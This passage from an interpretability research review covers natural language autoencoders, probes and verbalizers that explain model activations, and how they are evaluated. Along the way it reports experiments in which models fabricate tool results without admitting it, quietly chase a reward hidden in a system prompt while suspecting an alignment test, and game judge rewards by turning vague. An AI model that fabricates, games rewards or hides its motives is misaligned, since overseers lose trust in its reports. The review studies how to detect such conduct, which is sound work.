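| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

The explanations "horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four candidates. "Horizontal" receives no reward because the two remaining candidates cancel out, while "right or up" receives a large reward because its two are close together. The two explanations are equally informative under Andreas and colleagues' proposal that a translation is right when it induces the right beliefs.

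Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

$$x_t = a_t H + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor has to estimate which part of $x_t$ is the random noise $\epsilon$. In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right but the noisy copy, after rescaling, lies at (0.55, 0.5), between right and up. At the example's noise level, a perfect reconstructor without the explanation would assign a probability of 51 percent to right and 44 percent to up. Its best guess would be (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best guess to (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.008, so the explanation now earns a reward for ruling out up.

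The amount of noise matters. A nearly clean copy gives the activation away without any explanation, and pure noise brings back the original problem. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2 \, d\lambda$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ rises as the copy goes from mostly noise to mostly signal. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores on average about $\log 2$ more than no explanation, which matches the value of halving the number of candidates.

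On real models, Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful as ordinary ones and contained fewer unsupported claims.

| Target model | Assertion risk, ordinary NLA | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, ordinary NLA | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

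Accuracy at identifying properties of the source changed by less than one percentage point for each of the three models. Accuracy at predicting whether the model would answer or refuse fell slightly for two models and rose for the third.

The improvement is real, but the derivation doesn't explain it, because it shows that the ordinary reward leaves out some information, not that it encourages false claims or that the new reward discourages them. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs limit what they can attribute to the new objective. Even the best Flow-NLA makes unsupported claims about 61 percent of the time.

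### Which claims are more likely to be true

If most claims are unsupported, readers need a way to pick out the more reliable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of reliability in the explanations of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims, sort them by specificity, and compare each one with the input text. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

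Claims about themes were true far more often than claims about details, so specificity was the most useful sign of whether a claim was true. For a passage about Korean history, a claim about the theme might say that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim names a figure called Jungjong, and the most specific claims give supposed quotations. Most of the false details were still related to the text. For example, one claim named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned, but the chronicle was of the right dynasty.

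The researchers also explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim made at the final token. True claims recurred more often than false ones, so Anthropic's auditors read explanations for their themes and give more weight to details that keep appearing.

However, ten neighbouring explanations are not independent, because they come from the same verbalizer and describe activations that share much of their content. Checking for repetition can therefore expose random errors but not systematic ones. A random invention such as Leeds would probably appear only once, but if the verbalizer regularly confuses greyhounds with whippets, "whippet" could appear at every token.

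The reconstructor was a weaker guide because deleting or flipping a single claim had effects too small or too noisy to settle any one case.

### Probes as a second reader

The judges described so far all compare explanations with the input text. Checking a claim against the activation itself requires another way to read the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations with the sparse autoencoder features active in the same activation, and generally found strong agreement. They could not measure the agreement precisely because the claims were often more specific than the features. A feature for dog racing would support "a dog race" but could not be used to check whether the dog was a greyhound or a whippet. Any mistakes in the feature labels also carry over into the comparison.

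A linear probe can test a more specific claim, such as whether the word "greyhound" occurred in the last 64 tokens. The probe takes only the activation as input, so the verbalizer's explanation cannot influence it. However, Dingeto's results for Qwen2.5-7B showed that a probe can recover few such details from an ordinary activation, so its failure to confirm a claim is only weak evidence against it.

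Dingeto's method, RECAP, deals with this by changing the target model. While the model trains, small linear classifiers called *heads* read its activations and try to predict chosen facts about the text. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the penalty for the heads' mistakes, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The model can reduce the second penalty only by storing the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Dingeto then ignores the heads and fits new probes, because the heads were trained together with the model and the two could have adapted to each other.

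Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words. A verbalizer generated claims that particular words had occurred recently, and a new probe scored each claim. The measure was AUC, which here is the chance that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims by the verbalizer | 0.82 | 0.96 |
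| True claims and lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Present and absent words outside the chosen 64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The middle row comes from an adversarial test. A program replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, trying every candidate word that was absent from the text and choosing the one that lowered the reconstruction score least. The best replacements lowered the score about 87 percent less than a random false word did, so the score was almost useless for detecting them. The RECAP probe still caught most of them, because editing the explanation does not change what the activation contains.

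The verbalizer also did better on the RECAP model, where 44 percent of the words it named had really occurred, compared with 6 percent on the ordinary model. It still left out much of what the probe could read, and neither a larger reader nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. The verbalizer can evidently fail to report a fact that the activation holds in an easily readable form, so a suitable probe is the better tool where one exists.

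The last row of the table shows the main restriction. RECAP helps only with content that someone chose in advance, and an auditor who already knows what to look for has less need of an explanation in English. The method also has costs:

- **Prediction.** With 64 words, the model's loss on new text rose by 0.010 nats per token, which Dingeto could not distinguish from zero. With 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, equivalent to a 15 to 22 percent increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.
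- **Upkeep.** When Dingeto went on training the model without the heads, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it.
- **Choice of target.** In one run with 512 rare words, the heads reduced their penalty by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes could read nothing. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

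RECAP also has to be part of training, so using it on a finished model requires further training. It establishes only that the activation stores a fact. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe can therefore confirm that an activation contains what an explanation claims, even if that information is irrelevant to the model's computation.

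### Rewarding true claims

An obvious next step is to train the verbalizer on the judge's verdicts. This is much like tuning a translation system against a metric, which raises the system's score faster than the quality of its translations.

Choosing the best of several finished explanations removes few false claims. Dingeto sampled five explanations of each activation and had a judge choose the most truthful. As measured by a different judge, this reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. Accurate explanations were too rare among the samples for selection to help much.

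Bazzani and Mossing put the judge inside the training. They took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished their 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an extra reward. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the input text, four continuations sampled from that point, and a shuffled group of explanations. It gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the software added

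$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward. They chose $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

This brief training substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. The explanations became a little vaguer (from 3.2 to 3.6 on a vagueness scale), and most other evaluations were unaffected. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final accuracy, though with a different prompt, so a second judge from another company would make this result more convincing.

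When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mainly because its claims became vaguer. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is true but would fit thousands of texts.

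Denamganaï explains why accuracy alone is a poor target. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a reward for any true statement can go to a verbalizer that conveys nothing. Denamganaï measures the *informativeness* of a claim $c$ as

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that the claim is true of. A claim true of every activation has an informativeness of 0, one true of half of them has 0.69, and one true of a single activation in a thousand has 6.9.

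Bazzani and Mossing anticipated the problem and instructed the judge to give almost no credit for vague statements that are technically true. But they also instructed it to penalize false details, so an uncertain verbalizer scores best by avoiding details. Suppose that a correct detail earned one point and a false one lost one point. Even the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer, which got 24 percent of specific details right, would lose an average of 0.52 points for each detail it mentioned. It would score better by leaving out specific details unless its accuracy passed 50 percent.

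In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation. A separate model then answered questions using only the reconstruction. During training, the first model produced eight reconstructions of each text, and a judge assessed whether they preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. The model was then trained to prefer the better ones.

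When a small Qwen3 model read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this training raised the overall question-answering score from 0.389 to 0.624, but also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from 1.5 to 36.6 percent. The language model that supplied the rewards also graded the answers, and it evidently did not penalize repetition much.

The method reduced one kind of invention. On summaries of patients' notes, reconstructions from Llama 3.1 8B's own activations contained an invented name 10 percent of the time, compared with 87 to 99 percent for verbalizers trained to answer questions. But they gave the correct name only 3 percent of the time, so they mostly avoided false names by giving none. The rate of invented names was already 6 percent before preference training, so that training did not cause the low rate. It did make the reconstructions less accurate about the patient's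 sex, which they conveyed correctly 96 percent of the time before the training and 70 percent afterwards, the same as a model that had no information about the patient.

### Claims that the text cannot settle

Except for the probes and features, every check in this section tests whether a claim is true of the input, but readers of explanations mostly want to know about the activation or the computation. Lek and colleagues exclude both claims about hidden computation and predictions about later text from their scores. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect Bazzani and Mossing's reward.

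Denamganaï extends the definition of what an activation establishes to anything a judge might read. The judge can confirm a claim only if it holds in every run of the model that would have shown the judge the same thing. A judge that reads only the input text can therefore confirm only what the text already establishes, however clever the judge is. A judge that also reads sampled continuations can confirm slightly more, because they show what the model tends to write next. If the model usually ends its couplet with "rabbit", this judge can credit an explanation that predicts the word, but it still cannot tell whether the model had planned the rhyme.

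Checking claims against the text instead of the activation can also make a correct claim look false. This may have happened in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, where the factuality reward clearly hurt only one evaluation. In that evaluation, they injected a concept into the model and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. The injected concept is in the activations but not in the text. A verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the text may also have learned to omit information found only in the activations, which is what an auditor most needs to find.

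For claims that a judge cannot check, it has to extrapolate from those it can. Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers report the rate of confabulation for checkable claims and treat it as a lower bound for the others, because claims about processing are harder to verify and nothing guarantees the same error rate for both kinds. These are good reasons to regard the rate for the other claims as unknown, but they don't establish a lower bound, because being harder to verify does not make a claim more likely to be false.

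Rewarding a verbalizer for factual claims makes it even harder to extrapolate from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. Before this training, the verbalizer produces both kinds of claim under the same pressures, so its accuracy on one kind is at least some evidence about the other. The reward corrects only the claims a judge can look up. The verbalizer could become very accurate on those claims while being no more reliable than before about what the model is planning.

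## Separating what the activation adds from the input text and the explainer's own knowledge

An explanation can be correct and still reveal nothing about the target model. Suppose the target processes a passage about the Balearic Islands that mentions paella, and a verbalizer, asked for the dish's country of origin, outputs "Spain". The target may have computed that answer and stored it in the activation. Or the activation may hold only the word "paella", with "Spain" coming from the verbalizer's own knowledge. In that case, an auditor could have got the same answer by giving the passage to any language model.

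Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Denamganaï considers a similar kind of information valuable for oversight, namely claims that the activation establishes but the input text does not. One example is a secret that the model learned in training and never states.

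### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of verbalizer. *Patchscopes* needs no training. It copies one token's activation into a run of a language model, which then completes a prompt such as "The official currency of". *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) is trained on LatentQA's questions and answers and reads the activations of every token in the text.

The benchmark, also used in earlier studies of verbalizers, consists of questions about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. An output counts as correct if the answer appears in its first 20 tokens. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same underlying model the text and the question, without activations. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of questions.

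| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither verbalizer beat the baseline, even though the scoring favoured Patchscopes. Patchscopes copies the activation into each layer in turn and gets credit for a question if any of the resulting outputs contains the answer.

This result is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the verbalizers. The target and the baseline are the same model with the same knowledge, so even a verbalizer that faithfully reported the target's knowledge could have tied with the baseline. The benchmark can test whether the activations retain information about the text, but not whether the target added anything to it.

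Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could recover enough of the text to answer this way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into text, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. When given the activations of every token, the separate model recovered the text almost perfectly (a BLEU score of about 95 out of 100), and Llama's average accuracy was again 0.64.

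A single activation gave a much poorer text, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. The text kept the original's structure but changed details, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these texts were still right about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for Patchscopes when it used activations from the same layer and had only one attempt per question.

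These experiments show only that a verbalizer could answer from recovered text, but some of LIT's answers suggest that it does. When the text mentioned "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", LIT said that New Zealand's official currency was the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. A verbalizer can also take its answer from the question. When the prompt for the same text asserted that the currency must be the shekel, LIT agreed.

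### Facts that only the target has learned

To find out which model's knowledge the verbalizer's answers reflect, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and fine-tuned the target on 500 short texts about each person. They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbalizer for that person's attributes.

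The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotype that the name suggests. The second version shuffles them among the people, and the third invents both the names and the attributes. These are the scores for country of origin with Llama:

| Version | Example | Text only | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.02 | 0.03 |
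| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scores twice as high as the text-only baseline on the original version, but the results on the shuffled version show that this is not evidence of privileged information. When LIT was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, 94 percent of its answers were the stereotypical country and 3 percent were the country that the model had learned. LIT's advantage on the original version probably comes partly from its short answers, since the baseline often used up its 20 tokens before giving an answer.

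The zero on the fantasy version is harder to interpret. The target could complete sentences about these people with 50 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the attribute, so it had learned the facts. But it might retrieve a person's country only when a sentence requires it, and then the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" would not contain "Veloria". To answer correctly, the verbalizer would also have to produce a word it had never seen.

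A follow-up experiment with 200 invented people suggests that the activations held some of the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 10 percent of the time if the answers were equally common. A linear probe tested on people outside its training set was right 18 to 38 percent of the time. LIT did about as well (15 to 33 percent) once its underlying model had learned about some of the other people.

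The opposite mismatch is more worrying for an auditor. Li and colleagues took activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not learned the fantasy facts and gave them to a verbalizer that had. A faithful translation would have contained none of those facts, but LIT's answers matched them 12 to 45 percent of the time. Guessing can explain the low end of this range but not the high end. In the same way, a verbalizer that has learned dangerous information could make a harmless model appear to contain it.

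All of these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and other verbalizers have done better. *Activation Oracles* also reports tests on PersonaQA, where all of its trained verbalizers extracted the fine-tuned facts better than Patchscopes did. Some information from the target's weights was therefore reaching the verbalizers. However, Patchscopes is a weak baseline, and the target's own recall of the facts seemed brittle.

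*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence, using models trained to play Taboo. Three copies of the same base model each learned a different secret word. All three then read the same text, and a verbalizer trained only on the base model explained their activations, giving three different answers. Neither the text nor the verbalizer changed, so the difference must come from the target's weights. The task may be easier than PersonaQA's fantasy version because the secrets are ordinary words in the verbalizer's vocabulary, and because representing the word is useful to a Taboo player whenever it is about to reply.

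### Four controls

These experiments suggest four controls for any claim that explanations reveal something about a model.

| Control | How to run it | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Give the question and the input text to a comparable model, without activations | That this model could do as well by reading the text | Whether a better reader could, and whether the verbalizer's training taught it the answers |
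| Inversion baseline | Recover text from the same activations and answer from that | That the recovered text is enough to explain the score | Whether the verbalizer is simply better at recovering text |
| Mismatched activation | Keep the question but use an activation from another text, or from the same text in a model with different weights | With another text, that the answer comes from the question alone; with different weights, that it comes from the text | Whether the model uses the information |
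| Knowledge mismatch | Teach the target facts that the verbalizer does not know | That the verbalizer supplied the facts itself | Why it fails, if it does, since the activation may not contain the facts |

Passing one control is not enough to show that an explanation draws on the activation. LIT easily beat the text-only baseline on the original version of PersonaQA, and its reliance on stereotypes became clear only when the facts were shuffled. For a verbalizer that reads a single activation, the inversion baseline is a fairer comparison than the full text, because much of the text may be missing from that activation. However, an auditor who already has the text still needs the full-text comparison to learn whether the explanation adds anything.

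### Making the recovered text visible

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* in effect turns the inversion baseline into a method, AVPO, in which one model recovers text from the activation and a second answers questions using only that text. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the fact was missing from the recovered text or the second model mishandled it. The first model never sees the question, so a leading question cannot change what it recovers.

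Zhao, He and colleagues used 250 harmful requests and compared the results with a floor, where the second model had no text, and a ceiling, where it had the original. After preference training, AVPO scored 0.77 for identifying what the user wanted, and the best verbalizer trained to answer questions scored 0.66. The floor was 0.07 and the ceiling 0.99. For identifying the category of harm, AVPO scored 0.78 and the best competing method 0.63, but guessing without any text scored 0.26.

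AVPO also works when the explainer comes from a different model family than the model it explains, which helps with the problem of shared knowledge. A small Qwen3 model recovered slightly more from Llama's activations than a Llama model did. With LIT, by contrast, average accuracy on Li and colleagues' benchmark fell from 0.64 to about 0.08 when they used Ministral to read Llama's activations.

The drawback is that AVPO is not trained to reveal privileged information, meaning what the activation contains beyond the input text. Its training rewards reproducing the input, so a perfect version would output text the auditor already has. If the activation also contained a plan or a secret, mentioning it would only make the reconstruction worse. AVPO is therefore better suited to measuring how much of the text an activation preserves than to finding what the model has added.

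AVPO also does not entirely remove the explainer's own knowledge. The model that recovers the text can still fill gaps with plausible inventions, as the inverter did with the Emirates Stadium, and the model that answers the question has its own knowledge. But AVPO is an improvement because the inventions now appear in a text that someone can compare with the original.

### Explanations that tell a model more than the text does

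Bazzani and Mossing found a case where explanations do outperform the text. They chose three facts about authors that would help a model predict the next word but that an assistant rarely has to state: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer.

Qwen3-8B then predicted each fact once from the document and once from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document. The test used 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of them. The activations therefore seem to contain information about authors that the model cannot readily produce when given the same text.

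The comparison has two weaknesses. The verbalizer wrote eight explanations at each point, so Qwen3-8B was comparing 32 to 64 descriptions with a single copy of the document. The verbalizer had also been trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. It may have learned from them how to infer an author's traits and applied that skill to text recovered from the activations. Training a copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same summaries from the text itself would help test this.

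Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations, so a more capable model could infer the facts from the text. Someone auditing Qwen3-8B could therefore ask Opus instead. Explanations of this kind would matter most for the most capable models, because there may be no better model to ask.

#### Hints and fabrications

The other two auditing tests concern the model's behaviour. In the *hint influence* test, Qwen3-8B read 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing sampled its answers to the last question with and without the square. They counted the hint as influential if the model chose the marked option with the square but answered correctly without it, and as not influential if it gave the same wrong answer both times. Using an explanation of the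 activation at the last square, a judge had to decide which kind each case was, with 438 cases of each.

This test controls for the text better than CoT Hints, because every transcript contains the same pattern of squares. Scores stopped improving early in training, and an improved NLA that also read other layers and earlier tokens did no better.

In the *fabrication* test, Qwen3-8B has to look up a fact, a citation or a status, but the tool it needs is broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the tasks where it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Explanations of activations from the invented passage sometimes revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had not fabricated anything, the judge wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of explanations.

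The low rate of false alarms shows that the verbalizer does not suggest fabrication everywhere. But a careful reader could probably detect the fabrication from the transcript alone, since no tool ever returned the information, so the test would need a text-only baseline to show that the explanations add anything. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLAs.

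#### What the reconstruction reward favours

Some of Bazzani and Mossing's scores stayed flat or fell while reconstruction kept improving. Others kept rising, such as the score for finding a Taboo player's secret word. For these, they suggest the reward may already favour including the information, and the verbalizer may just need more training to do so.

A related experiment shows that an NLA can end up recovering the input text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its explanations contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. Anyone with the input could therefore achieve most of the NLA's score by quoting a short part of it, without access to the activations.

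### Predicting how an edit changes behaviour

An explanation that reveals why a model behaved as it did should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called CHIVE to test this on behaviour nobody had planted. An agent reads a model's responses to real user conversations and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause.

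In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were the cause.

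Each edit gives a claim of the form "this change would affect how often the behaviour occurs". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use one of three tools up to five times. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

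| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Allowing more calls, showing more tokens, or having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts overnight did not help.

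The explanations usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found that the NLA's explanations stated the cause outright for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

The explanations changed the predictor's answers, mostly towards predicting no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that did not.

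Explanations helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The explanations gave no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would make no difference. In the second, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. The association with fame may have come from the verbalizer, or Gemma may have represented it without using it.

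#### How far the null result reaches

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets that researchers trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such a secret stands out as something absent from the prompt. In CHIVE, the causes are always in the prompt, because the labels come from editing it, so a reader of the transcript can already see every candidate. The explanations could still have helped by showing which candidate the model relied on, but they rarely did.

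The predictors were also far more capable than the models they were predicting. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors intervene on the target model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The null result therefore applies to reading activations with current tools. It does not show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

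People often defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues compared this use with a text-only baseline too. They described four puzzling behaviours from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes that the NLA had helped to find, and asked each model for its five best guesses. For every behaviour, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The descriptions came from people who knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and researchers can't tell from a list of guesses which one is right. Even so, these examples are weak evidence that an NLA finds causes nobody would have thought of.

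#### Asking a model about itself

A model could also have privileged access to its own internals without a verbalizer. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on the same amount of data about the other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the assistant did. On tests for problems such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

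That gap overstates the value of sharing weights, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading only the transcripts. The observer's lead over that stricter baseline is 0.079, and some of it may come from the observer's training rather than its access to the model's internals. Activation oracles scored 0.796 on the same tests, below the outside model.

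## Testing explanations by intervention and on a model with a known hidden objective

An activation is a state of a running program, so researchers can change its vector partway through a run and let the language model continue. An explanation that is right about what the activation does should predict how the output will change. Someone checking a translated letter cannot run this kind of test, because they cannot change what the author had in mind and see how the letter would have continued.

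Šekrst and Geld take their standard for such tests from earlier Anthropic research on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the researchers thought it first worked out "Texas". They replaced the feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The test could have refuted their account, because the account had no influence on the model's answer. But it took a lot of work for a single prompt. An NLA makes such tests easier, since its reconstructor can turn any edited explanation into a vector.

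### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor in this way:

1. The verbalizer explains the activation $h$ at one token.
2. The researchers edit the explanation, for example by changing "rabbit" to "mouse".
3. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited text into two vectors, $\hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{edit}}$. The difference between them is $\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edit}} - \hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$.
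4. The researchers run the target model on the same prompt again. At that one token and layer, they add the difference to the activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

5. The model continues from the changed activation, and the researchers compare its output with what it wrote before.

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simpler alternative, *direct patching*, replaces the activation with $\hat{h}_{\text{edit}}$, rescaled to the original length, so it loses everything in the activation that the explanation left out. Steering keeps that information, and the subtraction also removes any error that the two reconstructions share.

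The formula discards the length of $\Delta$, so an edit that barely moves the reconstruction produces as strong a push as one that moves it far. In Denamganaï's tests on a small NLA, changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees. Scaling such a difference up to $\alpha = 0.5$ would multiply it, and any noise in it, by about 18. A push of this strength at right angles to the activation would turn the activation by about 27 degrees, which is enough to disturb a model regardless of the edit's content. A fair test therefore compares the edit's effect with that of an equally strong push in a random direction.

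#### From rabbit to mouse

In the carrot couplet, the explanations at the line break pointed to an ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited every element of the rhyme in the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. Claude Opus 4.6 originally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". After steering, one of its lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

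At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some lines stopped making sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Direct patching did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, patching consistently produced "mouse" when it used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that on Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may preserve only part of it. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, because an intervention can fail even when the explanation is right.

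#### From reward to penalty

In the rhyme experiment, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely in any text. A second experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt, which gives the model its background instructions, contained a line of code that awards 0.2 points for an even number. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100.

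Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the line of code. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations described even numbers as rewarded. They also described the model as suspecting an alignment test and weighing odd and even answers without having settled on either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the bracket that closes the line of code, where the explanations mentioned the reward most strongly, and replaced references to reward with references to penalty. They averaged the resulting differences over five explanations, added the average at that bracket only, and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers became much more common. A random vector had a weaker effect, so disturbance alone does not account for the change. The steered model also always answered with a number, which a badly disrupted model might not have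 done.

The behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt changed how often the model gave even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup on the public version of the model. The experiment is useful for testing the method but is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 usually responds to rewards.

### What a successful edit proves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that the explanation captured the model's latent belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector just carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The result would still show that a state at that token affects the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition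 towards a certain kind of answer, since steering would move all three in the same direction.

The best reply is that even on the weaker reading, the target model responds to the vector for "penalized" much as an English reader responds to the word. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had used "penalized" as part of a private code, its vector would have represented something else, and nothing would have led the target model to avoid even numbers. The target model was never trained with the other two, so its behaviour is an independent check on whether the reconstructor maps words to vectors with their ordinary meaning. These particular words passed that check.

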